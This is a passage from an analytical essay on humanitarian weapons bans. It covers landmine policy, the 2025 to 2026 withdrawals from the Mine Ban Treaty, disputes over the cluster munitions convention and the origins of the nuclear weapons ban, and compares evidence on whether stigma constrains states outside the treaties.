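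Hegseth argues that minefields slow an attacker, steer him toward places where American firepower can reach him, and let a smaller force hold ground. He directed that the review recommend a policy with no geographic limits, under which regional commanders could decide for themselves whether to use mines. The armed forces may destroy only mines that are unsafe or no longer work. Interim rules to the same effect applied at once and remain in force until he signs a final policy.

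The interim rules still bar American forces from using persistent mines. Every mine they lay must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. They must also record minefields and warn civilians where circumstances permit. Most of these limits come from the revised CCW protocol, although the 30-day limit for all mines goes further. The Mine Ban Treaty has had less influence, but its wording appears in the rule that persistent mines kept for training may not exceed "the minimum number absolutely necessary". The United States therefore kept mainly the rules it had agreed to, which supports the argument for consensus more than the argument for banning a weapon without the states that own it.

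Critics doubt that the limits will protect civilians. The Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, a reprint of the Post's story, cites ordnance experts who have long warned that self-deactivating mines often fail. It also reports that Trump had ended the program that helps other countries clear mines. According to the memo, however, Trump only rescinded a Biden memorandum that covered both mine policy and the clearance program, and Hegseth's review is supposed to settle how the program continues.

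Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told the Post that the United States faces no threat against which mines are useful on balance. Campaigners have made that argument since the 1990s, and it may well be right. But if mines are useless to American forces, giving them up was no sacrifice, and campaigners can draw little evidence of the ban's power from the years of American restraint. Hegseth's case for mines implies that earlier presidents did give up something valuable.

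American mines reappeared within four months. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, photographs showed mines scattered across a residential area outside Shiraz. In a Washington Post story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), four munitions experts identified them as BLU-91/B anti-tank mines, which aircraft drop with a system called Gator. The United States is the only country in the war known to have it. The ban doesn't cover anti-tank mines, but Gator's dispensers can also hold anti-personnel mines, according to The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* (2026). Gator is one of the mixed systems that American negotiators tried to exempt in Oslo.

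TRT World reports that the images show no anti-personnel mines and that US Central Command would not comment. In April, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked which types of mine American forces had used, when and where. If American forces did leave out the anti-personnel mines, stigma is one possible reason. Another is that the likely targets were missile launchers, which are vehicles.

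### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

The other four large owners changed less, and mostly where change was easiest. All four accepted the revised CCW protocol and declared some form of moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines. China and Pakistan are not known to be producing mines now, but neither has promised to stop.

None of the four states has given up using landmines. When India and Pakistan came close to war in the winter of 2001 to 2002, less than three years after the ban took effect, both armies mined long stretches of their border. Russia has laid mines across large areas of Ukraine since 2022, causing hundreds of casualties. It had not voted for any of the treaty's rules, and its reputation was already so poor that using mines could do it little further damage.

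The treaty's effect on China is harder to judge. China has fought no major war since the treaty opened for signature, so its conduct would probably have been much the same without it.

### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

The political scientist Adam Bower makes the fullest case that the mine ban influenced states that never joined, in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), which also studies the International Criminal Court. He argues that a treaty can change what states generally regard as legitimate, even when the strongest of them oppose it. A clear rule with wide membership gives everyone a standard for judging all states, including those that rejected it. The mine ban also built on a principle that the objectors had already accepted, that armies must distinguish between soldiers and civilians. States outside the treaty therefore ended up having to justify their mines by its standards.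 Many moved toward its requirements while still denying that it bound them. Bower's most important example is the United States.

Bower's book came out when American policy was close to its strictest and Myanmar was almost alone in laying mines. Later events have removed some of his best evidence, but they have not refuted him, since he did not claim that the change was permanent.

An older argument explains the same record without giving the treaty much credit. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to scholars who had noticed that states usually keep their treaties and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They argued that governments choose which treaties to make and join, and prefer those that require little of them. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes a state depart from what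 it would have done otherwise. Almost perfect compliance with a shallow treaty is no evidence of the treaty's power, because the same states would have behaved the same way without it.

This selection problem is obvious among the parties to the mine ban, since some 70 of them had no mines to destroy. Non-parties did not choose to join, but a similar problem applies to them because they can adopt only the parts of the ban that require no sacrifice and still be praised for it.

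Much of the American record fits that description. The export moratorium came five years before the treaty. Every president who restricted mines made an exception, at least for a time, for Korea, the one place where the generals insisted they needed them. Good evidence also indicates that the army had lost interest in mines elsewhere. Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that American forces had used about 118,000 mines of all kinds in the 1991 Gulf War. The services could not show that any of them had harmed the enemy, and some commanders had been reluctant to use them for fear of injuring or slowing their own troops.

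Anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty left legal, provide another way to check whether stigma kept American forces from using anti-personnel mines. If it did, those forces should have kept using anti-vehicle mines. But their last confirmed use of air-scattered anti-tank mines before 2026 was in 1991, so both kinds stayed in storage for a generation. The simplest explanation is that an army fighting insurgents or advancing quickly has little use for minefields.

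Lack of interest explains the promises much less well. An army that no longer wants a weapon can leave it in storage without promising anything. The United States gave up production and announced this at the treaty's own conference, but it made no comparable promise about anti-vehicle mines as a class. It also paid for substitutes such as Spider, a system whose munitions can be set to explode only when a soldier sends the command. Clinton, Obama and Biden all named membership as a goal, which would make no sense if the treaty had no influence on them. Bower's argument is convincing on these points, and it probably also holds for the decline in production and trade elsewhere.

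The two explanations can be told apart only when a state suddenly needs mines, because stigma should then at least delay or narrow the decision. India and Pakistan showed no sign of delay in 2001, nor did Russia in 2022. Although the United States hesitated and limited itself to mines that deactivate themselves, it still sent mines to Ukraine.

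## Five European states leave the landmine ban, 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, no state had left the Mine Ban Treaty, whose members promise never to use anti-personnel mines. That summer Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice within two months of one another. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The five left because Russia, which never joined the treaty, was using anti-personnel mines in Ukraine.

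### From recommendation to exit

On 18 March 2025, the defense ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban. They said that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) adds that the United States had recently suggested it might attach conditions to defending its NATO allies. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty earlier that month.

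Finland reached the same decision separately. Its defense minister said in December 2024 that the country was considering withdrawal, and its prime minister backed it in April 2025. Latvia's parliament was the first to vote to withdraw, in mid-April, according to The Guardian's *Campaigners sound alarm as European nations move to exit landmine ban*. Lithuania's parliament followed in early May, and Finland's and Poland's in June. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) describes the approval process in all five countries as formal but rushed.

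| State | Joined the treaty | Gave notice in 2025 | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August | 20 February 2026 |

All five states had joined the ban late. The governments that did most to create it, including Austria, Canada, Norway and South Africa, are all still parties.

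At a meeting in June 2025, a group of African states led by South Africa urged the five to reconsider. In a statement, 101 Nobel laureates, including the former Polish president Lech Wałęsa, warned against leaving. At their annual meeting that December, the parties recorded only "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

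### What the five have done since

Finland is preparing to restart domestic production and build a million mines (Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*). It destroyed about the same number to comply with the treaty, finishing in 2015. *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (The Moscow Times, 2026), citing the Finnish broadcaster Yle, puts the cost at about 100 million euros, or roughly 100 euros a mine.

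Reports conflict on when Finland will have restocked its landmines. The Moscow Times expects it to finish by 2028. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *芬兰拟采购百万枚杀伤人员地雷* (2026) that production will only start in 2028. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) gives the end of 2027 for full operational capability, which would still be almost two years after Finland left the treaty.

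Poland, which had destroyed more than a million of its own mines by 2016, also plans to make them again. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland plan to make millions of mines. Prime Minister Donald Tusk wants Poland to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours of a threat, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*.

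LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reports that Lithuania waited for its withdrawal to take effect before opening official talks on buying or making mines. Lithuania's deputy defense minister had spoken of ordering tens of thousands. The article also cites a July 2025 report that Lithuania and Finland would begin producing mines in 2026, partly to supply Ukraine, which is barred from accepting them as a party to the convention.

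None of the five is known to have laid anti-personnel mines since leaving. The Baltic states are including mines in a joint defensive line along their borders with Russia and Belarus, but plan to lay them only if fighting starts.

### Why they left in peacetime

Article 20 of the treaty lets any party leave, provided it explains its reasons in full and waits six months. If the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. In Oslo the United States had asked for a right to leave if attacked, but the conference adopted nearly the opposite rule. The rule makes sense for a humanitarian treaty, since a ban that lapsed whenever a party went to war would protect hardly anyone.

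It also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave early. *Legality and Reality*, a brief by Théa Delval and Luca Rogers for ICDS, a defense think tank in Tallinn, gives this as one reason for the withdrawals. The five governments saw that Ukraine could not withdraw, so they left while they still lawfully could.

Article 20 is probably only part of the explanation. The treaty bans making and storing mines as well as laying them, and Finland's timetable shows how long it takes to rebuild a stockpile from nothing. A state that wants mines in the first week of a war would have to leave well beforehand, even if its withdrawal could take effect on the day the war began.

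### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

On 29 June 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced a decree proposing that Ukraine withdraw from the treaty. Under Article 20, withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war with Russia ended, so in July Ukraine instead notified the United Nations that it had suspended the treaty as of the 17th.

The Mine Ban Treaty has no provision on suspension, so Ukraine relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 62 of that convention lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances", but only if the state did not foresee the change. The change must also remove an essential basis of the state's consent and radically transform what the treaty requires of it.

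In *Challenging Ukraine’s Mine Ban Treaty “Suspension”* (2025), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School’s International Human Rights Clinic describe and reject Ukraine's argument for suspending the treaty. A bill in the Ukrainian parliament cited the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged not to use force against Ukraine. Ukraine says it relied on that pledge when it joined the mine ban and could not have foreseen that Russia would invade.

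The two organizations reply that any state joining a weapons treaty must expect to fight some war, even if it cannot predict which one. The ban applies "under any circumstances", a phrase its drafters took from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it allows no reservations. The restriction in Article 20 would also have very little effect if a party could suspend the treaty in wartime.

They also argue from Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, which leaves aside how the outbreak of war affects treaties. If they are right, Ukraine cannot use Article 62 at all. That alone would not make suspension illegal, because its legality would then depend on other law, including the Mine Ban Treaty itself. The treaty's wording provides a better argument, and a strong one. Even the ICDS brief, which is sympathetic to Russia's neighbors, finds Ukraine's position "difficult to sustain".

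At their December 2025 meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, the other parties affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension, so they consider Ukraine still bound. Making it comply is much harder. ICDS notes that other parties could try to bring legal proceedings, but they would first have to establish that any party may do so even if the breach did not harm it.

Ukraine promised in 2023 to investigate reports that its forces had fired mines by rocket in 2022. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement on compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty intersessional meeting* (2026) that it had still heard nothing about the investigation, and that Ukraine had not filed its annual report on its stockpile. Much of the evidence that Ukraine is making and using mines comes from social media posts by its own military units.

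Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch had called the original plan to withdraw "a symbolic move to gain political cover". If she is right, a government fighting for survival still felt it needed cover. This suggests that the stigma against landmines had not disappeared, although it does not seem to have kept the mines off the battlefield.

### What anti-personnel mines are worth

Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence argues for bringing back anti-personnel mines because Russia has vast stocks of them and uses them against a country that accepted the ban. It adds that the mines are a relatively cheap way to hold up soldiers advancing on foot.

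The ICDS brief, like Hegseth's memo, argues that minefields slow an attacker and steer him into the defender's fire. It adds that a wounded soldier needs others to treat and evacuate him, and fear of mines wears down the rest. In 2022, Ukraine retook more than 6,000 square kilometers in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions. Russia then built a fortified line more than 800 kilometers long, with trenches and dense minefields. The line did much to stop Ukraine's offensive the following summer. The Baltic defensive line would be up to 50 kilometers deep and would combine mines with bunkers, anti-tank barriers, rivers and lakes.

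Finland has a small population to defend its border of some 1,300 kilometers with Russia. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a paper from the Swedish defense research agency FOI, examines why Finland changed its mind about landmines. It lists Finland's demography, its economy, and political shifts there and in the United States among the causes, but gives the most weight to what the Finns learned from the war in Ukraine about how Russia fights.

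The fighting in 2023 is good evidence for minefields, but weaker evidence for the anti-personnel mines that the treaty bans. The ICDS brief deliberately discusses the tactics of all landmines together, including anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty never banned. The states leaving the treaty need to show what anti-personnel mines would add. One argument is that they would help against Russia's frequent attacks on foot. Another is that they stop enemy engineers from lifting anti-vehicle mines by hand, though the treaty already permits anti-handling devices for that purpose. It also permits munitions that explode only on a soldier's command. The brief doesn't estimate how much a defender loses by relying on these substitutes.

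Military sceptics such as General Hollingsworth have doubted the value of anti-personnel mines since the 1990s. The American audit of the 1991 Gulf War supports their view, but that was a short campaign in which the Americans were advancing quickly. The audit is less relevant to small states such as Finland or Estonia, which might have to defend their own territory against a slow infantry assault.

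Campaigners and the Red Cross rely less on that argument than on their view that the harm to civilians outweighs any tactical gain. The Baltic states could use self-destructing mines, but the mechanism sometimes fails. Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, has said that humanitarian law is made "for humanity's darkest days". On this view, a threat of invasion cannot be a reason to leave the treaty, because it was written for that situation.

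The mines would mainly harm the withdrawing states' own people, since these states intend to mine their own land. Mark Hiznay, an editor of the campaign's survey, warned in Common Dreams (2025) that clearance can take decades and enormous resources. Finnish and Polish authorities still receive requests to remove explosives from the Second World War. About 132,000 square kilometers of Ukraine, more than a fifth of the country, may be contaminated with mines and unexploded ordnance, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

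A government could reasonably accept that danger if it believed anti-personnel mines might prevent a Russian occupation. Those arguing publicly for leaving the ban have not established that mines might do this.

### Who left and who stayed

The exits have also created trouble between allies. Sweden remains in the treaty and reads its ban on assistance strictly. Nordic Defence Sector reports that Swedish forces therefore cannot take part in planning or operations involving Finnish anti-personnel mines, even though both countries belong to NATO and their defenses are closely connected. Canada, which leads the NATO force in Latvia, could face similar problems. It has expressed regret over the withdrawals but blamed Russia for them.

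Such complications may push Sweden toward a looser reading of the treaty rather than put pressure on Finland. Finland has just decided that it needs mines, and FOI expects the allies to need a quick way to reconcile military needs with their legal obligations.

Humanitarian disarmament assumes that a state benefits from giving up a weapon whatever its rivals do. The five governments stopped believing this once they thought Russia might invade them. Ukraine's foreign ministry has described mass Russian mine use as giving "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", which is how a state would see it if the ban were a bargain between rivals. The treaty's supporters had hoped its members would influence states outside it, but the threat from Russia, which never joined, led these five members to leave. Destroying their stockpiles did not prevent this, because mines are cheap to replace.

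The treaty still has 162 parties, and by early December 2026 no sixth state had left. Many of those parties never had mines and face no threat of invasion, so the behavior of parties with hostile neighbors is better evidence of the treaty's strength. Norway has stayed, and it also borders Russia, though for a much shorter distance than Finland. Cambodia and Thailand have stayed too, and Cambodia has answered Thailand's accusations with denials instead of claiming a right to defend itself with mines.

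Lebanon joined the treaty after the European withdrawals began, although Israel, with which it has fought several wars, remains outside. Lebanon has mined land to clear, and mines would probably do little to stop an Israeli attack, which would come largely from the air. Finland and the Baltic states are preparing for a large army to invade by land, which few of the remaining parties have to plan for.

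## The 2008 cluster munitions ban: manufacturers, lenders and allies

Many of the small explosives in a cluster munition, called submunitions, fail to explode on landing and then lie in the ground like landmines. Norway, Austria, Mexico and other states spent several years seeking rules on the weapon in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but the United States and Russia repeatedly blocked negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association. Israel used cluster munitions on a large scale in southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006. That November, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced a separate conference in Oslo because the CCW was still unable to act, Disarmament Diplomacy reported.

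The Oslo process used the same method as the landmine ban. In February 2007, 46 states promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. They included France, Germany and the United Kingdom, all past users or producers of the weapon. Negotiators adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008, and 94 states signed it in Oslo that December, by ReliefWeb's count. It took effect in August 2010.

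Some of the parties gave up large arsenals. Germany has destroyed 573,700 cluster munitions and the United Kingdom about 191,000, according to *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, an annual survey by the Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigned for the ban. The United States did not join, and in 2011 it put its own stockpile at more than six million. Diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks later published show that American officials lobbied allies during the negotiations, especially over joint military operations and American stockpiles abroad.

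### Investment as a form of assistance

The convention forbids its parties to use, make, store or transfer cluster munitions, or to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do so. The ban on assistance does not mention money. Campaigners argue that it covers investment anyway, because manufacturers need capital and whoever supplies it helps to make the weapon. At least 38 parties and signatories agree. A few, including Germany, Japan and Sweden, have said they disagree.

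Eleven parties to the treaty have passed laws that explicitly ban investment in cluster munitions. Government pension funds in seven countries have excluded some or all manufacturers, including funds in Sweden, whose government does not think the treaty requires it. According to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*, 88 financial institutions had similar policies by 2017. But these exclusions had not cut off capital to two American companies, Textron, which made a cluster bomb, and Orbital ATK, which made a key component for it. The same campaign had found nearly $25 billion still invested in them.

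The convention could still discourage companies from making cluster munitions in countries that had not joined it. The best evidence comes from Singapore, where the only manufacturer, Singapore Technologies Engineering, stopped making them in 2015. The company's president told the Dutch peace group PAX in a letter that this was partly because "we often get asked by the investment community" about them. Israel has not joined either, but Elbit Systems, which bought the country's last manufacturer in 2018, said two years later that it had stopped making that company's submunition and "all other munitions that are prohibited under the Convention on Cluster Munitions".

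The ban also makes it harder for companies from non-party states to advertise cluster munitions. At a Paris arms fair in June 2024, the organizers shut down Indian and South Korean displays of the weapons, which French law forbids anyone to promote. Manufacturing continued in South Korea, however, where the defense ministry confirmed that a contractor had produced cluster munitions that year.

### Why Textron stopped

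Textron was the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs. It made the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, or CBU-105, for use against vehicles. On 30 August 2016 the company announced that it would stop making the bomb because orders had fallen. In a regulatory filing quoted by Inside Defense, it explained that sales had relied on foreign customers and needed approval from both the administration and Congress, and that "the current political environment has made it difficult to obtain these approvals." Textron gave no sign of moral doubt about the bomb, which its spokesman called "smart, reliable" and lawful, according to Business Standard's *Last US cluster bomb maker to cease production*.

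Textron came under political pressure over Yemen, where Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International had documented a Saudi-led coalition's use of the company's bombs. On 27 May 2016 the Obama administration suspended deliveries of the weapon to Saudi Arabia, citing its use in or near civilian areas. Three weeks later the House of Representatives came within 12 votes of writing a suspension into law. Human Rights Watch's *Statement during Open Society Foundations event* (2016) describes the treaty as "crucial" to Textron's decision, "even if Textron will never admit it". PAX believes investor pressure also contributed, although it had counted almost $12.5 billion still invested in the company.

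Textron lost foreign business partly because the US government was reluctant to approve sales, so lost orders and stigma are hard to separate. The weapon's reputation clearly mattered, since the suspension applied to this bomb in particular. The treaty's effect is less clear, because neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia had joined it, and pictures of injured Yemeni civilians might have caused the same outcry without it.

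Textron had also lost its most important potential customer, the United States, long before. The country last budgeted money for new cluster munitions in 2007, the year before negotiators adopted the treaty. If the American armed forces had still been buying the bomb, Textron could probably have survived the loss of Saudi orders. Most likely, weak demand at home left the product dependent on exports, and the scandal over Yemen then made exports too difficult. The treaty may have strengthened the case against the weapon, but Textron's statements don't establish that.

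A government can also find another supplier when a company stops production. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that Israel agreed in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the US Department of Defense under a three-year contract, so production has resumed in a country whose last known manufacturer had given it up. Romania's Aeroteh had also renounced the weapon, but the coalition's 2026 survey found evidence of new production there. Investor pressure seems to work best when governments are not placing orders.

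### Article 21 and joint operations

The ban on assistance worried states whose armies fight alongside American forces. If an American aircraft dropped a cluster bomb during a joint operation, an allied officer who had helped plan the attack might have broken the treaty. Unlike the Mine Ban Treaty, the cluster munitions ban includes a special rule for this situation.

Article 21 of the convention lets parties "engage in military cooperation and operations" with non-parties that might use the weapon. It also obliges parties to discourage that use and to encourage non-parties to join. Of NATO's 32 members, 23 now belong to the convention, and many of them would probably have stayed out without this compromise.

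Governments disagree about how much the article permits. On the loosest reading, a party's soldiers could guard an ally's cluster munitions, refuel the trucks carrying them, pick out targets, or even call in the strikes, according to Common Dreams (2009). Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who has worked on the treaty for Human Rights Watch, replied that this would make the duty to discourage use meaningless. The Cluster Munition Coalition has tracked governments' positions on this and two related questions.

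| Does the treaty ban this? | Parties and signatories answering yes | Parties known to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Assisting a non-party's use during joint operations | At least 38 | Australia, Canada, Japan, United Kingdom |
| Transit, or storing a non-party's stocks | At least 34 | Australia, Canada, Japan, Netherlands, Portugal, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Investing in manufacturers | At least 38 | Germany, Japan and Sweden, among others |

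Docherty's reading fits the text better, since a state can hardly discourage an attack while choosing its targets. But the four governments that take the loosest view of joint operations are all close military allies of the United States. Around 2021, they and Lithuania also used Article 21 to argue against condemning all new use outright. Their view weakens the ban's leverage over the United States, the most important non-party to influence.

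Allies did have some early effect. In 2010, the year the convention took effect, the United States removed its cluster munitions from Norway and the United Kingdom. The British government wanted them gone even though it did not think the treaty required this. But the United States did not have to destroy them, and it kept other stocks in Europe, including in Germany.

### American shells for Ukraine

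On 7 July 2023 the United States announced that it would send cluster munitions to Ukraine. Neither Ukraine nor Russia has ever joined the convention, and both had already used the weapon in the war. By October 2024 the United States had announced seven transfers, which included artillery shells that hold 72 or 88 submunitions each and missiles that hold several hundred.

The Department of Defense said that fewer than 2.35 percent of the submunitions in the shells would fail to explode, but kept the test data secret. Older data for the same types indicate a failure rate of 6 to 14 percent. A shell with 72 submunitions would leave one or two unexploded at the official rate, and between four and ten at the older rates. By citing a low failure rate, the department acknowledged that it had to answer the humanitarian objection, but its answer was weak because outsiders could not check the figure.

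Leaders of at least 22 countries, including 11 NATO members, expressed concern about the decision to supply the weapons, but six more transfers followed. In July 2025 the House Armed Services Committee voted 42 to 15 against a bipartisan proposal to cut off funds for such transfers.

The transfers broke no treaty obligation of the United States or Ukraine, but they raised a legal question for Germany, which is a party. In July 2024 the German broadcaster NDR reported that shells from an American depot at Miesau, in Germany, had been crossing Germany and Poland on their way to Ukraine. Germany agrees that Article 21 does not excuse assistance, but the coalition counts it neither among the states that consider transit banned nor among those that consider it allowed. If allowing transit counts as assistance, Germany had a duty to stop the shipments, which would have meant obstructing its main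 ally's aid to a country that Germany was also arming.

Bulgaria may face the same problem more directly. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the coalition's latest survey. Bulgaria is a party to the convention, which it has said bans both transit and assistance in joint operations. If the Bulgarian company goes ahead, the government will have to either enforce that interpretation against a company supplying Ukraine or abandon it.

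### Lithuania's withdrawal

The government of Lithuania, which had never used, produced or stored cluster munitions, decided in July 2024 to leave the convention. It gave notice that September, four days before the parties' annual meeting, which it did not attend. The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Lithuania was the first state to leave this convention or any other treaty that bans a whole class of weapon for humanitarian reasons.

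In its withdrawal notice, Lithuania cited Russia's widespread use of cluster munitions in Ukraine and its own need for "a full spectrum of defensive tools". It promised to choose munitions with self-destruct features and to keep protecting civilians, so it still felt obliged to answer the case for the ban. Only nine years earlier, it had been the lead co-sponsor of the first UN General Assembly resolution supporting the convention.

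Lithuania also complained that no other state in its region had followed it into the treaty. Germany and the Nordic countries other than Finland are parties, but Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland never joined. Five states on NATO's eastern flank left the landmine ban, but only Lithuania left the cluster munitions ban, because the other four were not parties to it. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the cluster munitions ban is more durable.

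At least 47 states expressed regret or concern about Lithuania's decision to leave the cluster munitions ban. The parties urged Lithuania to reconsider and offered "a constructive dialogue", but it left. Its withdrawal may have made the five exits from the landmine ban easier, though the war in Ukraine is enough to explain all five.

### Use, production and casualties in 2026

Vanuatu joined in September 2025, which brought the number of parties back to 112. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party since negotiators adopted the text in 2008. Five non-parties used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. The weapons were also used in May 2026 in northern Mali, which is a party, but researchers could not establish who used them.

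Production is spreading among non-parties. The 2025 survey found evidence of new production in four countries, and the 2026 survey found it in nine: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. The researchers found no new production in the United States, but found signs that it intends to start again.

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, up from 314 the year before. Humanity & Inclusion (2026) calls this the second-highest annual total since the survey began. Ukraine had 927 of the casualties. Attacks in Ukraine and Myanmar caused 946 of the casualties worldwide, and submunitions left over from earlier attacks caused the other 117.

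Some governments that use cluster munitions and have not joined the convention still try to justify themselves. Myanmar has argued that its bombs do not meet the convention's definition of a cluster munition. Thailand's army insisted that it had aimed only at military targets in Cambodia. Neither excuse helped the people who were bombed, but both governments evidently thought they needed to offer one.

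Votes at the United Nations are a poorer guide to what non-parties will do. China voted for the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the convention in 2024 but is now among the countries with new production of cluster munitions. The United States abstained in 2024, then voted against the resolution for the first time in December 2025, joined only by Russia.

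## The 2017 nuclear weapons ban: how it was made and what it says

Nearly every state belongs to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognizes five parties (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) as nuclear-weapon states, and the rest promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline. Of the four other states with nuclear weapons, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

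States without nuclear weapons had little means of enforcing Article VI of the NPT. In 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. Hall (2016) points out in *NATO Shores Up Hegemonial Power Through Nuke Deterrence* that this ended the pressure of a renewal date. In 2010 the parties adopted a 64-item action plan. By the spring of 2014, the five nuclear-weapon states had together produced little more than work on a glossary of nuclear terms, according to *A Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons* (2014), by the British campaign group Article 36. Its account leaves out the cuts that the United States and Russia were making under their bilateral New START treaty, which still let each side keep 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

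### The humanitarian initiative

At the NPT's review conference in May 2010, all the parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". *Tracing Notions about Catastrophic Humanitarian Consequences* (Caughley, 2023) credits this statement with giving nuclear disarmament new impetus. Diplomats had usually discussed nuclear weapons in terms of deterrence and strategic stability. The new wording drew attention to the victims instead, as the landmine campaign had done.

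Sixteen governments signed a joint statement on these consequences in 2012. Eighty signed one in spring 2013, and 125 had endorsed it by autumn, by Article 36's count. More than three quarters of all states supported the 2015 version, according to the ICRC (2016).

Three conferences developed the argument. Norway hosted the first in Oslo in March 2013, Mexico the second in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria the third in Vienna that December. *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW*, by the Austrian diplomat Kmentt, recounts that researchers presented new work there on what a nuclear explosion would do and how one might happen. A joint statement from 2013, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), concludes that nobody could deal adequately with the effects, and that only eliminating nuclear weapons entirely can guarantee they are never used again.

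Evidence on accidents was important to the campaign because a government that relies on nuclear weapons can accept everything the researchers said about the harm and reply that fear of it prevents war. General Lee Butler, who once commanded all American nuclear weapons, recalled a bomber crash in North Carolina after which investigators found that six of the seven safety devices on one bomb had failed. Such incidents show that deterrence carries a risk of its own, but not whether the world would be safer without it. That also depends on how many wars nuclear weapons have prevented, which nobody knows.

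Austria closed the Vienna conference with a pledge to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Treaties already banned chemical and biological weapons, but none banned nuclear ones outright. European Leadership Network's *The Austrian pledge on nuke elimination will make a difference* also quotes a promise to work with others to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons, so stigmatising them was an official aim from the start.

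The pledge began as a strictly national commitment, Kmentt writes in the chapter *2015* of his book on the initiative. Austria then opened it to other governments as the Humanitarian Pledge, and the Daisaku Ikeda Website's *The Humanitarian Pledge* counts 121 that signed. In the copy published by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition, the signatories call on all NPT parties to fill the gap as a way of carrying out Article VI. They presented a ban as part of the NPT bargain, a view their opponents later disputed.

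### Prohibit first, without the possessors

Disarmament campaigners had long wanted a nuclear weapons convention, a single treaty under which the nuclear-armed states would destroy their arsenals on an agreed schedule. Those states would have had to lead the negotiations, and they had no interest in doing so. Article 36's *Banning nuclear weapons without the nuclear armed states* (2013) proposed that states without nuclear weapons prohibit them first, in a short treaty that the possessors could not block, and leave the details of elimination until a possessor was ready to negotiate them.

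The group expected a ban to put pressure on countries that didn't join, much as the earlier bans had, through stigma, the need to justify staying out, and the influence of investors and allies. It cited a survey that found 298 financial institutions with money in 27 companies involved in making nuclear weapons. It also expected regular meetings of the parties to keep governments and campaigners working together.

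Article 36 did not expect nuclear-armed states to change their policies immediately, and it acknowledged that a ban would not guarantee that nuclear weapons would be eliminated. It opposed a narrower treaty banning only their use, which might have made possessing them seem legitimate. Some governments already claimed that possession was legitimate. Tony Blair, then British prime minister, said in 2007 that the NPT made Britain's right to possess nuclear weapons "absolutely clear".

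*Universalising the TPNW* (Ritchie and Kmentt, 2021) gives the same strategy a theoretical basis. It describes the treaty's ultimate targets as the nuclear-armed states and their "client states", the umbrella states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. Each ratification is supposed to add to the authority of the treaty's norms, even over governments that reject the treaty. Ritchie and Kmentt cite Bower's work on the landmine ban as evidence that this can happen.

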